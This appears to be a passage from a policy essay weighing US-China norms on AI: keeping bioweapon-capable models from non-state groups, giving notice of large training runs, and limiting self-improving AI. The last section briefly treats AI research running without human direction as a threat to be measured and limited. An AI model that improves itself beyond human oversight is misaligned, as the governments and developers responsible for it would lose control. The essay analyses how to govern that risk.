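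**Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups** is the norm in which the United States and China share the strongest interest, because terrorists with a biological weapon could threaten both. In 2004 the Security Council unanimously required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from such groups. Fearon considers the spread of these weapons a greater danger from AI than great-power war. Ferguson proposes that the two countries use their joint dominance to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the superpowers did with the bomb.

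His rule would be too broad, because Mythos-level models also help people repair software. A ban on publishing them would also hurt China more than the United States, since open-weight models are central to what China offers other countries. Like Open Skies in 1955, the rule would be equal in form but not in effect. A narrower rule looks feasible. It would require developers to test whether a model gives serious help with biological weapons before they publish its weights. Outsiders could check part of this by downloading and testing published models, but they could not check how well companies protect unpublished models from theft.

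**Notice of very large training runs** resembles a 1988 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range ballistic missile launch, including tests. That notice revealed little because satellites could already detect the launches. Satellites can also detect large data centres, but not the start of a training run, so notice of a run would reveal more. If leaders expected an abrupt breakthrough, a frightened rival could even use the notice to time an attack.

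The two governments could begin with less sensitive information. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring, for analysis, how much AI output a country can produce and how quickly it could redirect its computing power in an emergency. Governments could also exchange rough versions of these figures. This would not prevent a dangerous project, but it would give officials practice in disclosing information and checking the other side's disclosures. Notice of individual training runs is more realistic as a second step.

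**Limits on AI that improves itself** would address what Amodei and others fear most, but they have the poorest prospects of any norm on this list. The nearest precedent is the 1952 proposal to ban hydrogen bomb tests, which at least drew a clear line. AI already helps engineers write the code for new models, and no agreed point separates that help from AI doing the research itself. A government that expected self-improvement to bring a decisive lead would also fear cheating on this norm more than on any other.

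Such limits could still be worthwhile even without a treaty, because a country's own AI could endanger it. Each government could first require its companies to report how much of their AI research runs without human direction, and the two governments could then compare how they measure it. Until they agree on a measure, neither could tell whether the other had broken a limit.
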